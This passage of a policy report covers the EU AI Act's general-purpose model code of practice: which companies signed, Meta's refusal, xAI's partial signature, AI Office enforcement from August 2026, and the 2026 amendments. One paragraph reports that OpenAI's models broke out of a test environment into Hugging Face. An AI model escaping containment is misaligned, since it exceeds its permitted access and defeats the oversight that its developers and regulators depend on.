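Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Parliament, welcomed the code as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about how the EU would implement it, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

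### Who signed and who refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies that France and Germany had wanted to protect from binding rules. The companies had to comply with the Act whether or not they signed, so signing does not mean they had come to support it. The Commission offered signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal clarity, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*.

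Meta refused to sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to The Express Tribune. Meta had signed the White House commitments in 2023, which no authority could enforce. The EU code is also voluntary, but a regulator can use it to judge whether a company is obeying the law, so an unclear promise could carry more legal risk.

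xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission accepted this but said that xAI would have to show by other means that it met its duties on transparency and copyright. Companies can therefore choose the parts of the code they find useful, although the legal duties behind the other parts still apply to them.

The EU has since used the same method for AI-generated content. By the end of July 2026, more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling such content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

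### Enforcement since August 2026

The year without sanctions ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office's new powers include demanding documents and having a model withdrawn from the market (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In November 2023, the Spanish presidency had predicted that the office would be the first body in the world with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), Euronews said Brussels was now the world's top AI regulator.

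The office has modest resources for that role. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They may have to examine models from companies with thousands of engineers, so the office will depend heavily on what providers disclose.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the company confirmed. According to Gao, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the office could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. Benifei's complaint does not establish whether this incident met the legal definition of a serious incident.

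The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have signed the code or met the aims of its three chapters in another way. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Before August, Mätzler had found the office very cooperative.

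The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. The channel for these companies goes back to the presidency's draft of 28 November 2023, which gave them a right to complain. They are well placed to notice when a provider's documentation is missing or wrong, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

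The EU amended the AI Act just before enforcement began. Dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year halt to the Act, and the Trump administration had pressed Brussels to soften its technology rules. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

The amendments kept the system of binding duties and voluntary codes. The European Parliament described the changes as simplification that maintained the law's main provisions. Legislators changed the wording of Article 56, as the online edition *Article 56* notes, but the AI Office still treats the code as one of two ways to comply. During the April negotiations, the Council of the European Union (2026) was also discussing how to divide supervision between the AI Office and national authorities when a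 company builds an AI system on its own model. That question concerns who supervises finished products such as chatbots, not what model providers must do.

Legislators gave much more relief for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. They postponed the rules for some of these systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. General-purpose models had no harmonised standard at all, but their providers could use the code of practice in the meantime.

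In 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to regulate applications of AI by law and leave models to codes of conduct. Instead, the EU began enforcing its rules for models while many of its rules for applications were still on hold. Codes, which the three countries had promoted as an alternative to binding duties for models, helped make those duties enforceable on time.
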